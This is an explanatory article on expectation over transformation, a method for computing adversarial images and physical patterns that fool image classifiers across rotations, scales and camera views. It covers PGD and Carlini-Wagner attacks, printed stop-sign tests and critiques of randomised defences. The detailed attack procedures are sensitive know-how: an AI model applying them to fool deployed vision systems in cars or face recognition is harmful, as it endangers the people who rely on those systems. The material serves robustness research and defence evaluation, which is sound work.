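# Expectation over transformation: adversarial examples that survive changes of view, and the defences tested with them

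## What an adversarial example is and how one is computed

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for computing an image, or the surface pattern of a physical object, that makes an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer even when someone rotates or resizes it, changes the lighting or photographs it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), which first circulated in 2017. The paper's best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a standard classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Researchers soon applied the same calculation to classifiers that used randomness as a defence, which helped to show that several published defences were much weaker than reported.

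Expectation over transformation extends an older technique, which fools a classifier with one fixed image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered assorted photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. Over 64 such images, the average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 steps that an ordinary image file can store. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, also used gradients to evade several widely used classification algorithms.

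### Images, probabilities and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Inception v3, which many experiments in this field use, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 268,203 numbers in all. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255, so the image becomes a vector x with entries between 0 and 1.

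A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a probability P(y|x) for each class y. A neural network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and then the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

A gradient is a list of slopes. Training uses the slopes of the network's error with respect to its internal weights, and changes the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the image. There are 268,203 of these, and each gives the rate at which the probability of some class would change if one pixel value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, also computes these with little computation.

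In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why changes too small to see can affect a model's output. It needs only a linear model, one whose score is a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values. If every pixel value moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of the weights. The change to each value stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with n. For example, if n = 268,203, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255 (a single brightness step), the score rises by about 10.5. In a two-class logistic model, that raises a class's probability from 0.1% to 97%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

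Random noise does much less damage, because its effects on the weighted sum mostly cancel. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, a person could hardly read them, but the classifier still labelled 51% correctly. Computed changes about a sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Measuring the change

The attacker needs a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the picture for another. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it depends on how one measures distance. Most of the literature uses a family of distances called ℓp:

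‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p), where v = x′ − x

With p = 2, the formula gives Euclidean distance, which combines the changes over the whole image. As p goes to infinity, it gives the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single value. An ℓ0 distance, which counts altered pixels, is also used. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but acknowledged that none matches human perception exactly.

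The most common budget is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) equates this with 8/256, while other papers write 8/255, but the difference is immaterial. Within this budget, a pixel's red value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. That is a faint change of shade, but every value in the image can change by the full 8 at once.

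Budgets measured in different distances are hard to compare by eye. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, whereas the customary ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also normalise their ℓ2 figures by the number of pixels, which is why a budget of 0.005 appears in their results.

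### Climbing within a bound

The standard targeted problem starts from an image x and a wrong class y_t that the attacker has picked:

maximise log P(y_t | x′)

subject to ‖x′ − x‖p < ε, with every entry of x′ between 0 and 1

The logarithm keeps the slopes usable when the target's probability starts near zero, as it usually does, without changing which image is best.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the quickest way to attack such a problem, the fast gradient sign method. Write J for whatever quantity the attacker wants to raise, here log P(y_t | x′). The method computes the gradient of J once and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction of its slope's sign:

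x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

This would be optimal if the network were exactly linear. Since it is not, slopes measured at x can be wrong a short distance away, and it pays to take small steps and measure again. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

x_(i+1) = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇J(x_i)))

Here α is the step size and Proj returns the image to the permitted region. (The name says descent although J goes up; minimising −J is the same thing.)

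For example, a pixel value might be 100 in the original image, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0–255 scale. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, so the value might begin at 105. The slope at this pixel is positive, so the value moves to 107. The slope is positive again, so the value moves to 109, which is outside the budget, and the projection clips it to 108. By the next step the other pixels have changed too, so the slope at this one may have turned negative, in which case the value drops to 106. Each step updates all the values in the image at once, and the attacker then runs the network again to get a new gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. The number of steps varies widely, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and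 10,000.

This climb is not guaranteed to reach the highest point in the region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, and they conjecture that no other method using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind.

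### Paying for distance instead

An alternative drops the bound and charges for distance. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the attacker maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖p

where L is a loss that is high when the attack works. For a chosen target one can put log P(y_t | x′) in its place. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem, and λ acts as a price. If λ is too high, the best image is the original, unchanged. If it is too low, the attack works but alters the image more than it needed to.

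Szegedy and colleagues already used a penalty of this sort, but Carlini and Wagner's version became standard. It minimises ‖x′ − x‖p + c · f(x′), so a large c has the same effect as a small λ. They tried seven candidates for f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The one they chose is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero once the target's logit is the highest. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, though it then changed the image more than necessary. They therefore searched for the smallest sufficient c for each image, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each.

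PGD with a bound gives the share of images that an attacker can break with changes up to a fixed size, while the penalty form gives roughly the smallest change that breaks each image. The penalty form also has the practical advantage of accepting any differentiable distance, whereas PGD needs a region that is easy to project onto. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues chose the penalty for EOT partly for this reason.

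### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error, so J becomes the loss on the correct label. Targeted attacks are harder, and they are also more informative on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may mean little, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out. Tramèr and colleagues note that papers proposing attacks tend to run targeted ones, while papers proposing defences tend to test against untargeted ones, because these choices make their results stronger.

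An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their aims. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, its weights and a full description of any defence. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values that will be drawn. Much of the later dispute depends on this condition. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the network's outputs.

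In the black-box case, the attacker has no direct access to the target's gradients but can use a transfer attack, which computes the example on a network the attacker does have. This can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, examples computed against one network often fool another. The rates in their digit experiments ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. An attacker without such a network can train a substitute on the target's answers to chosen queries, which is the method of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method from neural networks to other kinds of model and tried it on commercial machine learning services.

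### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image counts only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack and the attack then fails, so "lower means a stronger attack" (*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, 2026). The figure depends on the attack as well as the model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model scores 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, at the same budget of 4/255.

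The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with their one-step method, and cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues restated the idea as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

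The inner maximization is an attack on the network with its current weights θ, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch, the training procedure runs PGD on the images (Madry et al. used seven steps on CIFAR-10), then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. The strength of the inner attack matters because, when the allowed perturbation was large, the networks Madry et al. trained on one-step examples had no resistance to PGD.

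Their CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, gave these results:

| Attack | Where the gradients came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

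A tester who had tried only the attack in the last row would have thought the problem solved.

Progress since then has been slow. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) traced a rise on this task from 44% for the Mądry network to 71% on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The best model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% on attacked images and 93.6% on unaltered ones. Training for robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Across 96 robust models, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points compared with the same or a similar architecture trained in the ordinary way. The right ceiling for robust accuracy is also below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images,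 because the alteration has made the original label wrong in roughly a tenth of them.

### Why attack and defence are unequal

All these percentages are upper bounds on robust accuracy. If an attack breaks 54% of the images, the true robust accuracy is at most 46%, and a better attack may lower that bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. A mathematical proof could supply a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner judged proofs substantially harder to obtain in practice, and most defences come with experiments only. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) wondered whether a completely effective defence would ever exist.

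Defensive distillation shows that attacks can fail even when adversarial examples exist. The defence trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and in its designers' tests it cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then ran their own attacks on it and succeeded on every image, finding adversarial examples that the earlier attacks had missed. Any failed attack may have the same explanation, especially under gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop helping the attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Evaluators therefore came to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence after it is finalised.

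## 2015 to July 2017: the argument that a change of view makes adversarial examples harmless

An ordinary attack finds pixel values that fool a classifier on one exact image. A camera never reproduces that image exactly, because the distance to the object varies, the lens adds blur, the sensor adds noise, and software may crop and resize the result before classification. Between 2015 and 2017, several groups found that small changes like these often made the classifier correct again. Some of them concluded that adversarial examples posed little danger to systems that work from a camera.

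### Cropping the image

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) proposed a change of view as a defence. Foveation is named after the fovea, the small part of the retina that sees fine detail. In their experiments, a foveation crops the image to one region and resizes that region to fit the network's input.

Their explanation builds on the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. Luo and colleagues found that this model holds only for small changes, and only in the parts of an image where the network recognises an object. Write δ for the perturbation, T for the crop and w for the weights of the linear model. The score after the crop is then roughly

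w·T(x + δ) = w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

The term w·T(x) is the object's contribution. A crop should hardly affect it, because networks trained on ImageNet see objects at many sizes and positions. The perturbation contributes w·T(δ), which is large before the crop because the perturbation closely matches the weights pixel by pixel. Training doesn't preserve the network's response to a perturbation that has moved or changed size, so the crop should shrink this term. When Luo and colleagues measured the two effects separately, the crop changed the perturbation's contribution more than the object's.

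They then attacked three ImageNet networks, using the smallest perturbation their optimiser could find for each image. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

| Network | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then cropped to the object | Attacked, then cropped to salient regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
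| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

The object crop used a box that a person had drawn. The saliency crop used a model's predictions of which parts of a picture attract the eye, so it needed no human help.

These figures overstate how well the defence works, because the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier only just moves an image across the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance can move it back. When Luo and colleagues gave every image a perturbation of the same size, an average of 5.3 per pixel, the object crop raised AlexNet's accuracy from 11.7% to 54.0%, compared with 81.9% on cropped images with no attack.

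Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the crop. A perturbation computed on the cropped image cut AlexNet's accuracy from 81.9% to 1.8%. They then shifted the crop slightly, so that about 12% of it was background, and accuracy rose to 76.8%. They concluded that a defender can always switch to a crop that the attacker did not use.

Foveation has had modest success as a defence since then. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on images that lose sharpness and colour away from a chosen point, and attacked them with a refined version of PGD. On ImageNet their method kept 17.2% accuracy under white-box attack, against 0.1% for an ordinary network and 43.5% for an adversarially trained one. The random noise they added in training helped most, followed by the blur. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues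 (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, report an average gain of 27% under attack from a foveated design, but only over a standard network with no defence.

### Printed images and simulated cameras

The first test with a real camera gave this argument less support. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts that in 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, computed with the fast gradient sign method and two iterative attacks, and photographed them with a phone. An Inception classifier still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs, so adversarial examples could survive being printed and photographed. But the camera faced the page almost squarely, as Athalye and colleagues later pointed out, so the experiment provided little evidence about the effect of angle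 or distance.

Kurakin's group measured the loss with a *destruction rate*. It counts only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it:

destruction rate = (fooling images that the transformation restores to the correct label) / (all fooling images)

Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 80 images, and the classifier labels 20 of them correctly once someone has printed and photographed them. The destruction rate is then 25%. A high rate means the transformation protects the classifier. The rate depends on the attack as much as on the transformation, since a pattern that barely fools the classifier is easy to destroy.

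Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat" for the reading of text. Their example was a forged cheque. They printed and scanned an image, imitated the resulting distortions in software, and applied them to 10,000 adversarial images of handwritten digits, all of which the classifier had mislabelled. Shifting the images by one pixel raised its accuracy from 0% to 65.3%, blurring them slightly raised it to 58.6%, and trimming them from 28 to 27 pixels a side and enlarging them again raised it to 78.3%. Adding up the predictions from five such crops gave 90.9%. Turning every pixel black or white, a common step in reading documents, gave 99.2%.

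That last figure is impressive for digits on paper. But Graese and colleagues increased ε only until the classifier erred, so their perturbations, like those of Luo and colleagues, were barely large enough to fool it. Graese and colleagues also acknowledged that none of this protects a system that receives files directly from the attacker, such as an image filter.

Graese and colleagues extended the argument to self-driving cars with a calculation. A camera might take 30 frames of a traffic sign in a second. If the classifier gets each frame right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of 15 wrong frames is very small. They put it at C(30,15) × 0.1¹⁵ ≈ 1.55 × 10⁻⁶, although the product is 1.55 × 10⁻⁷. The error understates their case, but the assumptions matter much more. All 30 frames show the same pattern to the same network from nearly the same place, so their errors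 are unlikely to be independent. The 90% figure is also an assumption about how often the attack fails. If the pattern fooled the classifier in half of all frames, the chance of 15 or more errors in 30 would be 57%, even if the errors were independent.

### Stop signs at two distances

In July 2017 David Forsyth and three colleagues at the University of Illinois tested the claim about cars using 180 photographs of stop signs, which they altered with three attack methods. Some attacks targeted a road-sign classifier, which only has to name a sign that fills the picture. Others targeted YOLO, a detector, which also has to find the sign in a scene. The group used much larger perturbations than usual, printed the altered images, photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the new photographs.

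For the iterative attack on the detector, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial patterns that stopped working once printed and photographed) rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. This was the group's main evidence that an adversarial sign works only within a narrow range of distances. They argued that an approaching car would recognise the sign correctly in most frames, so a running majority vote over the frames would give the correct result. At 0.5 m, however, about two thirds of the patterns still worked.

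Other results fit the conclusion badly. With the fast-sign attack on the classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as distance increased, so these patterns worked better from further away. The group attributed this to the coarser patterns that attacks on the classifier produced, which remain visible at a distance when fine ones have blurred. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that distance gives less protection against an attacker who can make the pattern coarse.

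YOLO also missed many of the clean signs. In one set of photographs it detected every sign at 0.5 m, including the adversarial ones, and none at 1.5 m, altered or not. An attack can only be judged on signs that the detector finds when they are unaltered, so there were fewer signs on which to judge the attacks at the longer distance. The attack on YOLO was also weak. It tried to disturb the detector's whole output, including the positions of boxes unrelated to the sign, and the group acknowledged that much of this effort was wasted.

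They then ran a road test, in which they fixed printed signs to a real stop sign, mounted a webcam on a car's windscreen and drove towards the sign several times while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely mistook an adversarial sign for anything other than a stop sign. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and the group attributed the error to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes. But YOLO detected all the printed signs, including clean ones, later than it detected a real sign, because they were smaller and blurrier. The test therefore covered only the last part of the approach, and it used only a few prints.

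A small laboratory trial suggested that the viewing angle also mattered. With the camera about 20 cm from an adversarial print of a stop sign, YOLO classified the sign as a toilet from one angle and as a stop sign from all the others. It classified the clean sign as a stop sign from every angle.

For *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Quartz asked other specialists about the group's conclusion, and they did not accept it. Ian Goodfellow read the same data as showing that the adversarial examples "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Forsyth himself was more cautious with Quartz than in the paper. He said that the experiment had examined a small question, whether straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that "more research is needed".

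### The gap in the argument

Put together, the case for safety runs as follows:

1. An attacker computes a pattern that fools the classifier on one image.
2. A camera on a moving car records many different images of the object, and never that one.
3. The pattern fails in most of the images that the camera records.
4. A system that takes a vote over many frames will therefore identify the object correctly.

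With some exceptions, the experiments support the claim that patterns fail in most images. But every pattern tested came from an attack on a single view. Such an attack does not favour a pattern that also works from ten other distances over one that works only in that view. The experiments therefore measured how often patterns survive by accident. A security claim has to hold against an attacker who tries to make them survive, which the experiments did not test.

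Luo and colleagues came closest to the missing test. They computed each perturbation for one crop and then tested it on another. In their linear model, the perturbation's effect after a crop is w·T(δ), and the model does not rule out a δ that makes this large for several crops at once. Such a perturbation might have to be bigger, but they did not measure by how much.

Work on a related defence had already given reason for doubt. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained a network to clean adversarial noise from images of digits before classification, which removed at least 90% of the errors. They then attacked the cleaner and the classifier together as one longer network and found new adversarial examples with smaller changes than before. For one classifier, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They concluded that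 an attacker can always compute gradients through a preprocessing step. A crop or a change of scale is also a preprocessing step, but an attacker cannot predict the precise distance and angle of the next photograph in the way that they can know exactly what a fixed cleaner will do.

A later experiment suggests that using several views gives little protection when the attacker knows them. As a baseline for their method, Shah and Raj built a classifier that rotates, shifts and shears each image in five ways and averages the five outputs. They held the five transformations fixed during the attack so that it could optimise one perturbation against all of them. Under this attack, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 2.0%.

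The Illinois group asked whether anyone could construct examples that remain adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. They expected such examples to reveal a good deal about how deep networks represent patterns, but thought that if none could be made, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact. In a follow-up that October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the group wrote that a pattern would have to withstand changes of scale, viewing angle and lighting to fool a detector, as well as shifts of the box that the detector draws around the object.

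Nicolas Papernot told Quartz in July that a more sophisticated attacker would simply design a pattern to work at different angles. Athalye (2017) had already done so by then, and described the work in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post that OpenAI published on July 17. He first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception v3 labelled one picture of a cat a desktop computer, but labelled it a tabby again after an enlargement of 0.2%, which moves the edge of a 299-pixel image by about a third of a pixel. Athalye then showed a picture of a cat that the model still labelled a desktop computer through changes of scale and rotation, because he had optimised it over many randomly transformed copies instead of one.

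## July 2017: optimising over a distribution of transformations

The full method behind that cat picture appeared later the same month, in the first version of the paper by Athalye and colleagues. That version had only two authors, Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The larger group revised it in October 2017 and again for publication in 2018, changing some of the mathematics.

The ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′ to which the classifier gives a high probability of the target class y_t. Expectation over transformation assumes that something happens to the image before the classifier receives it. The attacker controls x′, but the classifier's input is t(x′), where t is a transformation such as a rotation by 10° or an enlargement by 30%. The attacker can't know which t will occur, but can list the possibilities and give each a probability. This list is the transformation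 distribution T. The problem becomes

maximise E_(t∼T) [ log P(y_t | t(x′)) ]

subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, with every entry of x′ between 0 and 1

E is the expectation, or the average over T with each transformation weighted by its probability. If T contains only the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, the method is the same as the ordinary attack.

The logarithm can change which image is best when the attack averages over several views, though it can't in an attack on a single view. Suppose one candidate image gives the target probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in two equally likely views, and another gives 0.4 in both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.5 against 0.4, but its average log-probability is −2.31, against −0.92 for the second, so the second scores higher under EOT. The logarithm also makes most of the gradient come from views in which the attack is failing.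 The slope of log P(y_t) with respect to the target's logit is 1 − P(y_t), so a view in which the target already has 99% adds very little.

### Why samples are enough

A continuous range of angles contains infinitely many transformations, so nobody can compute the expectation exactly. The attack works anyway because the gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradients:

∇ E[log P(y_t | t(x′))] = ∇ ∫ p(t) · log P(y_t | t(x′)) dt

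= ∫ p(t) · ∇ log P(y_t | t(x′)) dt

= E[∇ log P(y_t | t(x′))]

Here p(t) is the probability density of the transformation t, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels of x′. The second line moves ∇ inside the integral. For a finite list of transformations, this works because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For a continuous range, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives two conditions that must hold: the random draw must not depend on the variable being changed, and the function must be differentiable. Rotation meets the first condition because the angle has the same distribution whatever the pixels are, so p(t) is constant with respect to x′.

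The last line is an average of ordinary gradients, and an attacker can estimate an average from samples. With K transformations t₁, …, t_K drawn from T, the estimate is

g = (1/K) · Σ ∇ log P(y_t | t_k(x′))

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true gradient. That holds even for K = 1, although a single sample is noisy. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* reviews variance bounds that grow with the steepness of the function but not with the number of variables, which helps here because there are 268,203 of them.

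Some random effects do depend on the image. Camera sensor noise, for example, is stronger where the picture is brighter. The usual solution is to write the noise as a standard random number z multiplied by an amount that depends on the pixel. The distribution of z is the same for every image, so the identity applies again, and ordinary differentiation handles the dependence on the pixel. In their October 2017 version, Athalye and colleagues state that EOT covers any distribution that depends on the image in this way, provided that the derivative exists.

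The identity fails when a transformation makes the output jump. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares two simple functions. The identity holds for ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, even though its graph has a kink. ReLU is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. The identity fails for a step from 0 to 1, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

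The black-or-white conversion that Graese and colleagues applied to their digits is a step of this kind. Suppose a pixel at 0.45 picks up some random camera noise and then turns white if it exceeds 0.5. Brightening the pixel slightly makes white more likely, so the expected output has a positive gradient. But every sampled gradient is zero, so their average is zero however many samples the attacker takes. Against such a transformation, the attacker also needs a smooth approximation of the step.

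### The loop

The complete attack adds sampling and averaging to PGD:

1. Set x′ to the original image x.
2. Draw K transformations at random from T.
3. Apply each of them to the current x′, run the network on the K results and compute the target's log-probability for each.
4. Differentiate each log-probability back through the network, and then back through the transformation, to get its slopes with respect to the pixels of x′.
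5. Average the K gradients and move x′ a small step in that direction.
6. Clip every pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Return to step 2 with new draws, until the target's probability stops rising.

The second half of step 4 is needed because the network's gradients refer to positions in the transformed image. If a rotation moves pixel 12 to position 40, the gradient at position 40 belongs to pixel 12. Each of the K gradients must therefore be mapped back to the original pixels before averaging. Backpropagation does this automatically if the rotation is part of the computation.

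Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, published working code for the loop. He first ran an ordinary attack that made Inception v3 label a cat as guacamole, using a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 100 steps. Rotating the picture by 22.5° made the attack fail. He then optimised over angles between −45° and 45°, with ten new angles at each step, a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps. The average loss, or negative log-probability of the target, was 0.080 after 50 steps and 0.0023 after 300, which correspond to typical target probabilities of about 92% and 99.8%. Inception v3 now labelled the rotated picture as guacamole.

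The loss didn't fall steadily. It rose from 0.0035 at step 200 to 0.0066 at step 250, presumably because each figure comes from a different set of ten angles. The method took 300 steps with ten samples each, which requires 3,000 passes through the network in each direction, against 100 for the ordinary attack. Athalye also gave the robust version a perturbation budget four times as large, but he didn't look for the smallest budget that would work for either attack.

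The code builds ten copies of the network, applies a random rotation to the input of each and runs the ordinary attack on their average loss. It contains no special procedure for averaging gradients. OpenAI's post of July 17 similarly describes EOT as an attack on "a large ensemble of stochastic classifiers" that rescale their input at random. A defence that randomly rescales or rotates its own input is also such a classifier, so the code can attack it without modification.

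### Fixed scales and random scales

In OpenAI's post, Athalye reports a single altered picture of the cat that fooled the classifier at every scale he wanted, even when the attack could change only the pixels of the cat itself. It matters for this that EOT draws new scales at every step. To see why, imagine three attacks that each try to make a classifier label a cat an oil filter at every zoom level from 1x to 5x, with ε = 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. If each attack succeeds at the scales it optimises for, one would expect results like these:

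| Attack | Scales used in the optimisation | Zoom levels at which it should work |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1x | 1x only |
| PGD on an ensemble | Five fixed scales | Those five only |
| EOT | New random scales at every step | The whole range from 1x to 5x |

The ensemble is the most useful comparison with EOT because it also optimises one image for several views at once. Its five scales are fixed, so the optimiser can find a pattern that lines up with the pixel grid at exactly those scales. Enlarging an ordinary adversarial example by 0.2% was enough to make it fail, so the ensemble's image may fail at many scales between the fixed ones. EOT draws new scales at every step, so a pattern that depends on an exact scale doesn't help at the next step.

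Earlier attacks had optimised over fixed sets of images. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues optimised coloured eyeglass frames over a collection of portrait photographs to fool a face recognition system. Athalye and colleagues point out that these portraits all showed the face from the front, so the frames did not have to work from other angles. Universal perturbations are single patterns, also optimised over many images, that fool a classifier when added to almost any image. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that these patterns don't inherently survive transformations.

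The Illinois group had asked whether anyone could construct an adversarial example that survives changes of view. The cat in OpenAI's post shows that this is possible for changes of scale in software, but a single example can't show how often EOT works.

### An example with two pixels

A classifier of two-pixel images shows what the averaging does. The pixel values, a and b, both start at 0.5. The target label's score is 3a − b, which starts at 1.0, and the classifier gives that label when the score exceeds 1.08. Each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.05. Two views are equally likely. One leaves the image unchanged, and the other swaps the pixels, which makes the score 3b − a.

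The ordinary attack uses only the unswapped view. The slopes in that view are 3 for a and −1 for b, so the attack raises a to 0.55 and lowers b to 0.45. The score becomes 3 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 1.20, well above the threshold. In the swapped view, however, the score is 3 × 0.45 − 0.55 = 0.80, lower than before the attack.

EOT averages the slopes of the unswapped view, (3, −1), and the swapped view, (−1, 3), to get (1, 1). The attack therefore raises both pixels to 0.55, and the score is 3 × 0.55 − 0.55 = 1.10 in either view.

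| | Score, as is | Score, swapped | Views with the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 2 |
| Ordinary step | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |
| EOT step | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2 of 2 |

Lowering b was the right move in one view and a costly one in the other. EOT gives up that part of the attack and keeps only the part that helps in both. (This step uses the sign of the average slope, so it matters that the attacker averages first. The signs of the two separate gradients cancel, and an attacker who sampled one view at a time and moved by its sign would wander back and forth.)

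The surviving part of the attack is weaker, so it needs a larger perturbation. The ordinary step raises the score by 4ε in its one view, so a budget just above 0.02 would have been enough to cross the threshold. The EOT step raises it by 2ε, so adding a single view doubles the necessary budget to just above 0.04.

Now let the score be a − b, which starts at 0 and becomes b − a in the swapped view. The average slope is (0, 0), because any change that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. No perturbation of any size can raise both, so the distribution is too wide for an attack on this classifier to succeed in both views.

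### Why a wider distribution needs a larger perturbation

The same reasoning works for any number of pixels if the score is linear. Let w be the weights, δ the perturbation, and A_t the matrix that carries out transformation t. The average change in the score is

E[w · A_t δ] = v · δ, where v = E[A_tᵀ w]

The vector v is the average of the weights after each transformation has been undone. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the largest average gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values in v. This sum was 4 for the single view in the example, 2 for the two views with 3a − b, and 0 with a − b. Averaging can only cancel weights, so the gain is never more than the average gain from attacking each view separately. If the weights are similar across views, as they are for very small rotations of a smooth pattern, little of the gain is lost. Fine patterns of alternating positive and negative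 weights cancel quickly, and ordinary attacks rely on these patterns.

Luo and colleagues used almost the same linear model to argue that a crop would make a perturbation ineffective. Their argument holds for a δ chosen to match w, but not for one chosen to match v unless v is close to zero.

Real networks aren't linear, which helps the attacker. If the two-pixel score were the absolute difference |a − b|, swapping the pixels would leave it unchanged, and raising a while lowering b would work in both views. Networks trained on objects in many positions respond to some features wherever they appear, and EOT can exploit these. The linear calculation shows why surviving a change of view is harder for the attacker, but it can't predict how much harder.

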